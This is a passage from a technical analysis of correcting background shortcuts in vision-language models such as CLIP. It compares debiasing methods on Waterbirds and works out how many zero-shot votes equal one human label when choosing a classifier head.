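$$\text{Dep}(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I\text{Dep}(Z_I,S)+\text{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T\text{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\text{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T).$$

Here Dep measures statistical dependence, $Y$ is the guessed class, $S$ is the guessed background, and the $\tau$ values set the weights. The vectors keep information about the class, lose information about the background and stay aligned with each other. After each round, the method guesses the classes again from the new vectors. It keeps the original background guesses because the new vectors contain less and less information about the background. On the hair-colour task with ViT-L/14, updating the class guesses raised worst-group accuracy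 from 81.1% to 86.1%.

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents DIAL, which uses a network to rewrite each image vector as a sum of a few learned components, then subtracts the components that match a named shortcut. A variant, DIAL+, doesn't need the shortcut's name. It finds suspicious images, such as those far from the average of their predicted class, and removes the components that most often decide the predictions on these images.

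The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before and after each correction.

| Method | What it must be told | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Nothing about the shortcut | ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| SAGE | Nothing about the shortcut | ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 47.8% |
| SAGE | Nothing about the shortcut | ALIGN | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| SegDebias | The region to keep | ViT-B/16 | 25.8% | 36.4% |
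| SegDebias | The region to keep | ViT-B/32 | 41.5% | 50.2% |
| SegDebias | The region to keep | ViT-L/14 | 45.3% | 71.6% |
| FairerCLIP | The shortcut, plus group labels for tuning | ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 74.8% |
| FairerCLIP | The shortcut, plus group labels for tuning | ViT-L/14 | 45.3% | 78.1% |
| DIAL | The shortcut | ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 52.8% |
| DIAL | The shortcut | ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 68.7% |
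| DIAL+ | Nothing about the shortcut | ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 42.3% |
| DIAL+ | Nothing about the shortcut | ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 69.2% |

Above 50%, the rule always picks an exact bird head over an exact background head. FairerCLIP and DIAL reach this level with every model in the table, and SegDebias with two of three. SAGE doesn't reach it with any of its five models, but it still improves the odds. With ViT-L/14, suppose landbirds on water are the worst group both before and after the correction. Plain agreement could not have picked the bird head before the correction, but it does afterwards if accuracy on waterbirds on land exceeds 57.7%.

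Whether a correction changes the choice depends on the value of $q$ before the correction. For SegDebias with ViT-L/14, the uncorrected selector already picks the bird head if its 45.3% accuracy is for waterbirds on land and it is right on more than 51.3% of landbirds on water. In that case, the 26-point improvement has no effect on the final classifier. On the hair-colour task, the uncorrected models were already above 50% in every group, so none of these corrections could improve the choice.

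A correction can weaken the evidence for the right head. SegDebias raised ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy by 10.6 points but lowered its average accuracy from 79.8% to 74.8%. If these are plain averages over the test images, the guaranteed minimum for $q$ falls from 0.596 to 0.496, just below the threshold for the rule.

Conversely, a correction that makes a classifier much less accurate may still leave it usable as a selector. Orth-Cali adjusts the text vectors so that prompts which differ only in the background become more alike. Yeo and colleagues found that it lowered ViT-H/14's accuracy from 50.3% to 18.1% in the worst group and from 69.5% to 41.9% on average. On the evenly split test set, that average gives $q=0.838-m$, where $m$ is the accuracy on matched images. If $m$ fell below 33.8%, $q$ would exceed 50% and the selector would still pick the bird head. This is possible because,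 in their analysis, Orth-Cali improved results on mismatched images but worsened them on matched ones. With exact heads, errors on matched images cancel, so overcorrecting for the background does not harm the selection.

FairerCLIP achieved strong results with settings that Dehdashtian and colleagues tuned on validation images with known classes and backgrounds. Anyone who has such images can use them to choose the head directly. SegDebias is more practical for a user without labels. It can also serve as a check, since a choice that changes when the background is neutralised probably depended on the background.

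### What one label is worth

If one head classifies exactly by bird and the other exactly by background, a single correct label on an image where they disagree is enough to choose between them. No finite number of zero-shot votes can settle the choice with certainty, so any estimate of how many votes are equivalent to one human label has to allow for human error.

Suppose a person labels an image wrongly 1% of the time, and the selector has $q=0.6$. For the majority of $n$ independent votes to be wrong at most 1% of the time, the normal approximation requires

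$$\frac{(0.6-0.5)\sqrt n}{\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}\ge 2.33,$$

which gives about 130 votes. One label is therefore worth about 130 zero-shot votes. If the person errs 5% of the time, it is worth about 65. At $q=0.55$ and a 1% error rate, the figure rises to roughly 540.

Unlabelled images are easy to get, so 130 votes may still take less effort to collect than one label. But treating 130 votes as equivalent to one label assumes that $q$ is above 1/2. At $q=0.4$, 130 votes would pick the wrong head 99% of the time, while the label would be as reliable as before.

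Choosing between blended heads takes more labels. The bird head with 85% accuracy spread evenly over the images was right on 425 of its 500 disagreements with the background head. One correct label from those disagreements picks the better head 85% of the time, three labels pick it 94% of the time, and five pick it 97% of the time. If the candidates also include heads that combine bird and background, at least one label should come from each cell. These numbers are consistent with the small label budgets that worked for DivDis.

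Labels can also test the rule itself when it has to choose heads for hundreds of tasks. One could take 30 tasks at random and, in each, label a few images on which the heads disagree. If the rule picked the right head in all 30, its failure rate on similar tasks would be below 10% with 95% confidence. The remaining tasks could then go without labels.

### Keeping all the heads

The rule doesn't have to make a choice. A simple version with abstention keeps the first head if $B(h_1)\ge 0.5+t$, keeps the second if $B(h_1)\le0.5-t$, and otherwise keeps both. For cells of $n_a$ and $n_b$ images, a margin of two standard errors is at most

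$$t=\frac12\sqrt{\frac1{n_a}+\frac1{n_b}}.$$

With 400 and 100 images, $t$ is 0.056. On the hair-colour task, with cells of 490 and 10, it is 0.16.

This threshold stops a constant selector from choosing, since its balanced agreement is 0.5. It also stops the successful selector, at 0.55, but it lets the failing selector pick the background head, because 0.375 is well below 0.444. Abstention protects against noise and weak preferences but not against a strong preference for the shortcut. A larger margin would mostly discard correct but narrow choices. It makes more sense to also abstain when rewording the prompts or using a second model changes the winner, or when the bird prompts and the background prompts favour the same head.

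Keeping both heads still gives a usable classifier, which outputs a class when the heads agree and refers the other images to a person. With exact heads and a mix rate of 0.5, it classifies half of the target images, all correctly, whereas the background head alone would classify all of them and get half wrong. The person's first label is also enough to choose which head to keep.
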